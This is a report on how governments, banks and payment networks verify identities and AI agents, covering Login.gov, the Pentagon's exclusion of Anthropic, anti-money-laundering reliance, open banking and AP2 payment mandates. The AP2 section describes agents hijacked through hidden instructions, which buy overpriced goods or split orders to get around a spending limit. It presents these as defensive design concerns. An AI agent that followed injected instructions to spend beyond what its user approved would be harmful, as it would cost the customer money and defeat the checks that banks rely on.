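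The obvious alternative was Login.gov, a login service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for other federal agencies. But in March 2023 GSA's inspector general reported that GSA officials had misled those agencies for years. Eighteen agreements dating from September 2018 to January 2022 falsely claimed that Login.gov met or was consistent with IAL2, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Officials Misled Federal Agencies on Login.gov Compliance*. The inspector general testified that GSA knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 checks, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Login.gov Knowingly Misled Costumer Agencies for Years*.

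Login.gov verified phone numbers and addresses and consulted state driving licence databases, and a GSA commissioner, Sonny Hashmi, defended its protection against fraud. But it did not compare applicants with their documents, and a selfie match would have brought it up to IAL2, according to Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics*. Without that comparison, a thief who had someone's licence number, address and phone might have passed.

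Login.gov had left out face comparison, the kind of check that people objected to at the IRS. Comparing faces makes it harder to use a stolen document, but it also requires people to hand over sensitive data and shuts out anyone without a suitable camera. An agency can reasonably decide against it, as long as the agencies relying on its checks know that it has.

Agencies using Login.gov had no easy way to find out that it fell short of the standard, because they received only a login, without the evidence behind it. An employee who enrolled could have noticed that nobody asked for a selfie, but would have had to know that the standard called for a comparison to recognize the problem. The agencies could also have insisted on an independent certificate, which Login.gov did not have at that level. The case suggests that publicly owned services also need outside checks, since GSA had a service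 to sell just as a company would.

The IRS was more careful. It had planned to add Login.gov in the 2023 tax season but reportedly delayed over concerns about heavy traffic, according to Biometric Update's *GSA's Login.gov not ready for authentication volume IRS needs* (2023). TIGTA found that by June 2023 the IRS was using Login.gov for two services that needed only IAL1, the lowest identity assurance level. One of them takes short annual filings from small charities. An office could likewise accept a weak check from an AI provider for a task where a mistake would do little harm.

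GAO's *Identity Verification* (October 2024), an audit for Congress, concluded that GSA still had to address NIST's guidance and some technical problems. That same month, GSA announced a face-matching version of Login.gov that an outside assessor had certified at IAL2.

### Identities for agents

Governments use assurance levels to grade identity checks on people, but they have no equally settled system for software. NIST's draft project on agent identity starts with agents inside organisations, so it won't yet help a benefits office decide whether to accept a claimant's agent.

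US intelligence agencies are also starting with their own AI agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, called for a common identity system that would include them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Cossa said security staff had spent years giving each user and device as little access as possible, and were now giving agents everything they needed to work independently. Government agencies had no shared system for identifying AI agents. Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

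The proposed identity would work like a birth certificate and form the basis for deciding what an agent may do. Establishing identity first and then deciding permissions makes sense inside one government, which can set the permissions itself. But when a claimant sends an agent, the claimant has to give it permission.

Loosemore advises offices that receive requests from agents to limit what any agent can do. When an agent declares itself, the office should also check that the operator signed the request and that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. If either check fails, the office should refuse politely and give a reason. Loosemore recommends building on the login systems that offices already have and asking for no more information about the person than they need.

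Telling Verify's users why they were refused would have helped many of them, but they also needed another way to reach the service. The farm agency provided one through its drop-in centres. An office that admitted agents would likewise have to keep its website, telephone line and counter open to people whose agents it turned away.

Those routes may become busier. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The case shows how quickly cheap help can increase the number of requests, but people were behind these objections, so it doesn't show that agents are flooding offices on their own. Checking an agent's permission would not reduce the number of genuine requests.

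### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Royal Mail chose to leave Verify, but in 2026 the US government forced out Anthropic, a supplier that wanted to stay. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over what the military could do with the company's model, Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans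 and lethal autonomous warfare.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth bans military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
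| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| Late March | The California court suspends the ban while the case continues |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a separate designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Defense Department |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

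Civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which is normally better done before switching a supplier off.

The Defense Department needed longer. It gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials were still preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October. Like the Dutch government with DigiNotar, the department had declared a supplier untrustworthy while still relying on it.

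Not all of the government treated Anthropic as a danger. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

### Why two courts disagreed

The government had used two different laws. The one in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description, and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

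The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job, and two of the three appeal judges held that it requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

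The courts also took different views of what Anthropic could do to Claude. In California, no one disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. The Washington judges replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. Both points are correct. A customer that tests a model before using it is well protected against sudden interference but still depends on the supplier for the next model.

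Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse judged that the full court would probably agree to hear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026), while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

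### If Anthropic had been vouching for citizens

These agencies used Claude as a tool. None of the court findings concerns an office that relied on Anthropic to identify members of the public, and losing Anthropic's service would have harmed such an office more. An employee who loses Claude can switch to another company's model, but a claimant whose identity check was with Anthropic would have had to start again elsewhere, as Royal Mail's Verify users did. She might have failed the new check even though her right to the benefit had not changed.

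An AI company that vouched for claimants would also have the kind of power the Pentagon feared. Anthropic couldn't switch off a model already running on military systems, but a company that signs each approval can stop signing at any time. If it quarrelled with the government over terms, or a minister banned it, its users' agents could lose access to every public office on the same day.

A second way to log in would help here too. If the office gives her its own login after the first successful check, she can still reach her claim when the provider is gone. Someone making a first claim wouldn't have that login yet, so the office would also need staff who could check documents themselves.

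## When financial regulators accept someone else's check

Government offices could largely choose how far to trust Verify or Login.gov. Banks have less freedom, because anti-money-laundering laws require them to identify their customers and limit whose checks they may use instead of their own. Selling AI models doesn't by itself qualify OpenAI or Anthropic to provide those checks, and neither would checking more passports.

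### Using another bank's identity check

Suppose the customer with the heating bill lives in the US and wants to open a savings account at a second bank. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US federal regulation, requires the second bank to obtain her name, date of birth, address and an identification number. The bank must then verify her identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who she is.

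The second bank may use her first bank's check if:

1. she has, or is opening, an account or a similar formal relationship at the first bank;
2. relying on the first bank is reasonable in the circumstances;
3. the first bank has to run an anti-money-laundering programme and answers to a federal financial regulator;
4. the first bank signs a contract to carry out the agreed checks and to certify every year that it has put its anti-money-laundering programme in place.

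Lawyers call this arrangement reliance. The rule doesn't settle who is at fault if the first bank checked the customer badly. But when the Treasury and the banking agencies adopted it in 2003, they said they would not hold the second bank responsible for the first bank's failure, as long as the reliance was reasonable and the contract and certificates were in place. This protects the second bank from its regulators, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss if the customer turns out to be a thief.

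The international standard is stricter about responsibility. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lets countries permit firms to rely on another firm's customer checks under its Recommendation 17. The relying firm keeps the ultimate responsibility. It must get the customer's details immediately and make sure it can get copies of the documents without delay. It must also satisfy itself that an authority regulates, supervises or monitors the other firm.

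The EU follows the same approach in its 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027. Under the EU's *General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024), a bank may rely only on another "obliged entity", a business with its own anti-money-laundering duties and a supervisor to enforce them, and the bank remains responsible. The EU's *Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) adds that the bank must be able to get the identity information and supporting documents on request.

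A European bank can use reliance to establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns a business customer and what the account is for. It can't use reliance to monitor later payments. Even if an AI provider qualified, reliance would help the customer open an account, but it wouldn't let the provider confirm to the bank that she had approved a €400 payment.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must publish guidance on relying on another firm's customer checks, including checks made remotely. The European Union's *Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) sets a deadline of 10 July 2027, the same day the new rules start to apply, so banks may get little time to prepare.

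### Would an AI provider qualify?

| Condition | Where it applies | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has an account or formal relationship with the other firm | US | She has a subscription, but the other firm must be a financial institution |
| Reliance is reasonable | US | Doubtful while only some users have to show a passport |
| The other firm signs a contract and certifies its programme every year | US | It could sign, but would first need an anti-money-laundering programme |
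| The other firm has anti-money-laundering duties and supervision | US, FATF and EU | Selling AI models does not bring a company under these rules |
| The other firm hands over identity documents on request | FATF and EU | Anthropic promises not to share verification data so widely |

The supervision condition is the hardest to meet. An AI company can decide to check every user or rewrite its privacy promise, but it can't make a financial regulator supervise it.

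In Europe, Google is better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to have its checks accepted, because its Lithuanian subsidiary has held an electronic money licence since 2018. The subsidiary has anti-money-laundering duties and a supervisor, so a European bank might be able to rely on its checks. The bank could do so only for people the subsidiary had checked, not for everyone who uses a Google agent. In the US, Google's payments company is a money transmitter. Money transmitters register with the Treasury and hold state licences, but neither puts them under the kind of federal regulator that the US rule requires.

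US regulators can relax the rule by exempting a bank or a type of account from it. In 2004, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed not to act against brokers that relied on registered investment advisers, even though no rule then required the advisers to run anti-money-laundering programmes. That precedent would be of limited help to an AI company, because the SEC already regulated the advisers.

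### Hiring a company to do the checking

A bank can also outsource an identity check, for example by paying a contractor to compare a passport with a selfie. The contractor then works on the bank's behalf. Under the EU regulation, outsourcing differs from reliance like this:

| | Reliance | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose procedures does the other firm follow? | Its own | The bank's |
| Does the other firm need anti-money-laundering supervision of its own? | Yes | No |
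| Who is responsible to the supervisor? | The bank | The bank |

An AI provider could therefore become a bank's contractor without holding a financial licence. Under the European Union's *Outsourcing* (2024), the bank would have to notify its supervisor first, sign a written agreement and regularly check the provider's work. The bank would be fully liable for the provider's mistakes.

This would remove much of the convenience of having an AI provider vouch for people with one signed statement that could satisfy everyone. If fifty banks hired OpenAI, it would have to follow each bank's procedures and submit to each bank's checks. The banks could agree on a common procedure, but each would still have to supervise OpenAI's work.

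The EU also forbids banks from outsourcing certain decisions. The bank itself must decide whether to accept a customer, how risky she is and what counts as a suspicious payment. An AI provider could report that her passport was genuine, but it couldn't decide for the bank whether to accept her.

### Open banking, where the regulator vouches

European open banking comes closer to the heating bill because it deals with payments. Under a 2015 EU law, a customer can let a licensed company see her account or start a payment from it. Suppose she lives in Ireland and a start-up runs her bill-paying agent:

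1. The start-up applies to a national regulator, such as the Central Bank of Ireland. The regulator examines its managers, security and insurance, then enters it in a public register.
2. The start-up gets a certificate from an approved issuer, a certificate authority under government supervision. The certificate contains the start-up's authorisation number, the name of its regulator and the services it may offer.
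3. The start-up's server presents the certificate to the customer's bank and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The bank checks that the issuer is on the EU's official lists and that the certificate is still valid and covers payments. It can also look in the register to see whether the start-up still has its licence.
5. The customer approves the payment with her bank, for example in the bank's app. The bank ties her approval to €400 and to the energy supplier, so the approval fails if anyone changes either.

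The regulator is the trust anchor for the start-up, and the bank itself identifies the customer and records her approval, so neither check depends on the AI company's word. The scheme doesn't test the agent's behaviour, but a hijacked agent could send the money elsewhere only if the customer approved the wrong payee.

The bank needs both the certificate and the register because, if the regulator withdraws the start-up's licence, the certificate may keep working until the issuer finds out and revokes it. The register doesn't help against a break-in like the one at DigiNotar, because a false certificate could name a licensed company. The intruder would still need the customer's approval to take her money.

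Open banking rules also limit when a bank can refuse access. A European bank can't require a contract before giving a licensed company access. It may block the company only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. Under such a rule, Schwab could not have blocked Muse at its own discretion if Meta had held the licence and used the official connection.

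If a customer reports that she never approved a payment, the law normally requires her bank to refund her promptly. The bank can then recover the money from the start-up if the start-up was at fault, which is why the start-up must have insurance or a similar guarantee.

Step 5 is a nuisance if an agent is meant to pay bills overnight. The bank may skip it if the customer has put the energy supplier on a list of trusted payees, though it doesn't have to. British open banking has a neater solution, the variable recurring payment. The customer gives permission once, with limits that the bank enforces, such as £150 per payment and £300 a month. An agent could then pay the usual £90 bill without waking the customer, but would have to ask about the £400 one. The UK's largest banks first had to offer these permissions for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry then planned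 to extend them to household bills.

An AI provider that runs agents could apply for an open banking licence or work through a company that has one. The customer who runs open-source software on her own laptop doesn't need a licence, because she isn't providing a service to anyone else. But she can't get a certificate without a licence, so her agent would have to reach the bank through a licensed company.

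### How Brexit cancelled valid certificates

In 2020, more than a million people in Britain used apps that connected to their banks through open banking. The apps' makers held EU certificates, which depended on the makers being authorised under EU law. Britain had left the EU that January, and EU law would stop applying there when the transition period ended on 31 December.

In July 2020 the European Banking Authority (EBA) warned that British companies would lose their right to the certificates on that date, and called on the issuers to revoke them. The certificates had to be revoked because they would no longer be accurate, even though the companies had broken no rules and their keys were safe.

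British banks used the same certificates to recognise British apps. A budgeting app in London could therefore have lost its connection to a London bank, even though neither company had changed anything.

In November 2020, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) changed its rules to require banks to accept at least one other kind of certificate from an independent issuer. The body that ran open banking in the UK could supply it. The FCA allowed a transition period until the end of June 2021. The new rules protected connections inside the UK, but a company that wanted to keep serving customers in the EU needed a licence there.

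The replacement worked because everyone knew the date in advance and the FCA had authority over both the banks and the apps. If a new law or sanctions suddenly prevented an AI provider from vouching for a country's customers, no regulator could currently order that country's banks to accept a substitute.

### The unfinished US rule

The US has no equivalent licence. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule that would require banks to share a customer's account data with companies she had authorised. A company would have to get her informed consent and renew it every year. Banks could refuse access for security reasons, but no regulator would license the company or vouch for a certificate.

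The rule would not have required banks to carry out payments for these companies. An agent could have used the rule to compare the heating bill with earlier ones, but not to insist that the bank pay the bill.

Banking groups sued as soon as the rule came out. In August 2025 the CFPB began to reconsider it and asked, among other things, who may act as a customer's "representative". The answer could determine whether an AI company has any right to the customer's data. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. Without an enforceable rule, banks and data companies have to settle access by contract, which favours companies large enough to negotiate with JPMorgan.

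### Supervising the companies that banks depend on

Regulators can also supervise a bank's supplier directly. The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risks in finance. The European Supervisory Authorities first collected the registers in which banks and other financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed which suppliers' loss would harm the sector most, and named 19 on 18 November 2025. The 19 include data centre operators and telecommunications companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

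*Critical third parties*, part of UK financial services law, lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical only if a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designated four companies in July 2026 and five more on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

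| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Companies listed | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic listed? | No | No |
| Main powers | Request information, investigate, inspect, recommend changes, impose penalties in some cases | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules for these suppliers |

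Google and Microsoft also make AI models, but the UK government designated their cloud companies, and regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial sector. If a British bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators can supervise Amazon's part this way but not Anthropic's.

To make a company cooperate with an investigation, DORA lets the authorities charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total. The authorities can't fine a company merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, though, national regulators can make banks stop using the service. That is a far more serious threat to the supplier, but it is difficult to carry out if the banks have no replacement.

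It is also unclear how much control European authorities have over US companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that control over cloud providers could still be limited. Staffing is another constraint. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the European authorities' own team has about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each company, although national authorities also contribute staff.

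This kind of supervision would not make an AI company's statements about customers reliable. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation, and that banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The regulators look at whether a service can withstand and recover from failures, but they don't certify that a passport check was thorough or that a customer approved a payment.

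Both regimes cover suppliers to financial firms, so they could also miss an AI company that vouches for agents. If a million customers used ChatGPT to deal with their banks, OpenAI would be working for the customers. Unless the banks bought an identity service from OpenAI, they might have no contract with it to enter in their DORA registers, even if they relied heavily on its signatures.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

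In January the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury's July list includes the large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), the committee welcomed the list and added that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as financial companies use more AI.

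A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of firms' most important, or "high-materiality," systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*), which shows why the committee is concerned. The figure measures how widely firms use outside AI, but it doesn't show that they all depend on the same company.

In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that AI is concentrating the work of banks and funds among a few American suppliers, and described how a computer failure could spread, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. The ECB wants financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and to arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions. Firms can arrange a fallback more easily for a model that summarises documents than for a company that vouches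 for customers' approvals.

On 2 December, DORA officials said at a conference in Paris that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there is no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Companies may apply for designation voluntarily, and they have a commercial reason to, since a supervised supplier may find it easier to sell to banks.

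US authorities have relied more on general principles. Raja Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, writes in a personal capacity that US banking agencies apply broad risk frameworks to AI agents (Qasim, *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*). The agencies expect banks to combine new technology with controls, testing and accountability. This leaves each bank to work out what evidence to demand from an agent.

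Qasim also describes a law that lets banks share customer and transaction data with one another without risking civil liability. Banks can use the shared data to spot the same fraud at several institutions. This weakens one argument for having AI providers vouch for agents, which is that only the provider could see hijacked agents paying the same stranger from accounts at fifty banks. Unlike the banks, the provider would still see the instructions behind the payments.

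### Should companies that vouch for agents need a licence?

Governments could require a licence for any company that vouches for agents to banks. Like the open banking rules, the licence could require security standards, insurance and an entry in a public register, and give the company a right of access that banks can't refuse without good reason. It could also require the company to report a stolen key within hours. DigiNotar had no such duty to the Dutch government and didn't disclose its breach for weeks.

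A licence would give companies better protection than Cloudflare's list or a browser maker's root programme. A regulator doesn't sell a competing agent. It normally has to give reasons for refusing or withdrawing a licence, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

Licensing could help regulators notice risks to the banks themselves. If thousands of agents moved their users' savings out of one bank on the same afternoon, each following a sensible instruction to find a better interest rate, the bank could run short of cash. US law on brokers who place other people's deposits mainly restricts the banks, and a bank might not know that agents were behind the withdrawals. Regulators could require a licensed provider to report such movements.

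Critics of licensing can argue that it would strengthen the few companies that already dominate AI, because a two-person start-up may not be able to afford a compliance department as OpenAI can. The European example weakens this objection, since a company that only initiates payments needs €50,000 in initial capital. But lawyers, audits and months of waiting can cost more than that, so the rules for small companies would need to be simpler where their agents could do little damage.

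Another objection, that a new licence is unnecessary, is largely right for payments in Europe, because open banking already lets the bank check the company and get the customer's approval. The objection is less convincing in the US, which has no comparable licence, and for tasks such as opening an account or claiming a benefit.

A licence could also give people too much confidence in the agent. A regulator can examine how a company stores its keys and records approvals, but a new model version might behave differently the week after the inspection, and no one can currently test an agent well enough to certify that it is safe. Licensing therefore makes most sense for statements that a regulator can verify from records, such as which customer approved a payment, for how much and when.

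Governments could also abuse the power to license. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may try to exclude an AI company for reasons that have little to do with how well it does a particular job. An independent regulator and a right of appeal would help, but a court case can take months. Banks would need to know beforehand whether to honour a company's existing permissions during an appeal. Otherwise, its customers could miss payments on their heating bills before the case was heard.

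## Other parties that could vouch for agents

Banks and shops have options other than trusting AI companies or waiting for a licensing law. Card networks already vouch for some agents. Researchers and standards bodies have also proposed giving the job to company registries, to the organisations that run agents, or to customers themselves.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy wireless headphones for up to $150, and the agent finds a pair for $139 while she is asleep. The shop wants to know whether the agent is genuine, and her bank wants to know whether she agreed to the purchase.

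### Agents registered with Visa or Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, the signature scheme that AI companies use to identify their agents to websites. The main difference is where the public keys are. An AI provider publishes its own keys under Web Bot Auth, while each card network keeps a directory of keys for the agents registered with it. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Cloudflare checks these agents for shops. With a Visa card, the purchase would go roughly like this:

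1. The agent's developer registers it with Visa, and its public key goes into Visa's directory.
2. The agent opens the shop's website with a signed request. A tag in the signature marks the visit as browsing.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, finds the key in Visa's directory. It checks the signature and the expiry time, and rejects the request if someone has recently used the same nonce.
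4. The agent can add information showing whether the customer already has an account at the shop.
5. To buy the headphones, the agent sends another signed request, this time tagged as paying. It can include a token that stands in for the card number.
6. The shop submits the payment. Visa compares it with the customer's limits and looks for signs of fraud, and her bank approves or declines the $139.

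A Web Bot Auth signature only links a request to a web address, which a fraudster could have just registered. Under the card scheme, the shop also learns that the agent is "Visa-approved" (Visa, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). That is useful if Visa examines agents carefully before approval. Visa (2026) has announced a directory of verified agents and merchants, so an agent could also check that a shop is legitimate.

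In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the agent's signature covers only the shop's domain name and the page, so it doesn't protect the $150 limit. Visa enforces that limit when the payment reaches its network. It also ties each token to a particular agent and use, which makes a stolen token harder to spend.

Mastercard runs its own directory, so a developer who wants to reach all shops has to register with both networks. Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that the networks are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Mastercard and the bank Santander completed a live agent payment in March 2026, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

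These schemes could create a new gatekeeper. Cloudflare plans a setting that lets shops admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard while blocking most other automated traffic. A shop that used it would leave the choice of agents to two companies, fewer than there are large AI providers. But Visa and Mastercard have decades of experience settling disputes between customers and shops, and a shop that takes cards already depends on them.

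### What Visa and OpenAI each do

In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced that it would bring its payment network to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products. OpenAI had tried running a checkout of its own, but it made errors and charged shops 4% of each sale. Few shops adopted it, and OpenAI closed it in March, as Ortutay and Sweet (2026) reported in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*. The new partnership divides the work like this:

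| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Set the spending limit and decide which purchases need approval | The customer |
| Choose the headphones and start the purchase | OpenAI's agent |
| Identify the agent and replace the card number with a token | Visa |
| Enforce the limit and watch for fraud | Visa |
| Handle refunds and disputed payments | Visa |

Having Visa enforce the spending limit is safer than letting OpenAI enforce it on its own agent, because a hijacked agent that tried to spend $160 would have to get past Visa. But if the customer sets her limit inside ChatGPT, Visa has to rely on OpenAI to pass it on correctly.

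A spending limit also can't show whether the agent bought the right thing. If the agent bought a $139 toaster by mistake, the payment would still be under the $150 limit. Her bank might not notice the mistake either. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) says a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects most customers to approve each purchase at first. He suggested that after a thousand approvals, the agent might ask whether it should stop seeking approval. If the customer agreed, OpenAI's record of the original instruction would matter much more, because no one would have looked at the order before the agent paid.

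Some in the industry think the partnership gives AI companies too strong a position. The consultant Richard Crone told American Banker that Visa was equipping the AI company before the banks and retailers, and that "the one who enrolls is the one who controls" (*Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*). A customer who links her card in ChatGPT may seldom open her bank's app, which would give the bank fewer chances to ask her what she wants.

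### Who pays for the wrong headphones?

Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would judge disputes as it usually does, by asking whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the shop processed it correctly. These questions work well if a thief used the card or the shop sent the wrong item.

They work badly if the customer asked for wireless headphones and the agent ordered wired ones, because she did intend to buy headphones and the shop sent what the agent ordered. Forestell acknowledged that the approach might change when "something happened in the middle", and said Visa was collecting more data about agents' purchases to prevent such problems.

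SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Visa will handle chargebacks, but Visa won't necessarily bear the losses. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes the money back through the card network, and the shop usually pays. That would be unfair to a shop that had filled the order as placed. Visa's announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to paying for its agent's mistakes either.

Chargebacks911, a company that handles payment disputes, warns that card networks are introducing agent payments before anyone has settled who is liable. The company sells services for this kind of problem, so it has a reason to emphasise the risk. But the warning fits Bank of America's decision to block outside agents while it works out liability rules with their developers.

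### A spending limit signed on the customer's phone

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with differences between what the customer wanted and what the agent ordered. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, which uses one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. An "open" mandate sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a "closed" mandate covers one specific order.

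For the headphones, the steps are:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One lists acceptable headphones and shops, and the other sets the $150 limit.
2. A program with no AI in it, such as her bank's app, shows her the drafts. She approves them with her fingerprint, and her phone signs them.
3. Overnight, the agent chooses the $139 pair. The shop signs the order, including the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for exactly that order.
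5. The customer's digital wallet checks the payment against her limit and releases a payment token. The shop checks that the goods match what she approved.
6. The shop and its payment company return signed receipts.

A shortened version of the open payment mandate might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796551200,
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
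  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": ["Sound Shop", "Audio Barn"]},
    {"type": "payment.amount_range",
     "max": 15000, "currency": "USD"}
  ]
}
```

- `iat` and `exp` give the agent 24 hours to find something.
- `cnf` ties the mandate to one agent's key, so another agent that copied the mandate couldn't use it.
- `constraints` lists the shops the agent may pay and the most it may spend, in cents.

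AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably stop attackers from hijacking agents through hidden instructions, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and try to limit the damage. A hijacked agent might choose an overpriced pair at Sound Shop, but the wallet should refuse to pay more than $150 or pay an unknown seller.

### Where the limit could fail

A hijacked agent could also place a $139 order at each of the two shops, spending $278 in total while keeping each order within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate this way unless the earlier order was rejected, and its designers want ordinary code, not the language model, to control the signing key. Wallets and card networks may also refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. They should refuse them, because an attacker who controls the agent might get around the agent's safeguards.

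For regular bills, a customer can also set a total budget, which requires whoever checks the mandates to keep a running total. Suppose she allows 12 monthly heating payments of up to £150 each, with a budget of £1,200 for the year. After 11 payments of £100, only £100 remains, so a £110 bill fails even though it is below the £150 limit. The £400 bill exceeds that limit, so it fails immediately, and the wallet can ask her to approve it herself.

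Small software errors could undermine these limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum for each payment in cents, but gives its example budget and one example maximum in dollars. A wallet that misread a limit of 15000 cents as 15000 dollars would let the agent spend 100 times what the customer intended.

AP2 also leaves open who pays for mistakes. The mandates and receipts can prove what the customer approved and what the agent ordered, but the card network or a court still has to decide who bears the loss. If the customer's mandate listed the wired headphones as acceptable because she approved the draft without reading it carefully, this evidence would leave her with a weak case for a refund.

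### When the AI provider signs for the customer

AP2 allows two ways to prove that the customer approved the limits. Under the "User Credential" model, her phone signs the mandates with a credential from an issuer that the shop and wallet trust, such as her bank. Under the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the AI provider shows her the mandates, records her approval and signs them with its own key.

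| | Card network's web signatures | AP2 with a User Credential | AP2 with a Trusted Agent Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's device signs | Nothing | The limits | Nothing |
| AI provider or its agent signs | The web requests | The final order and payment | The limits, the final order and the payment |
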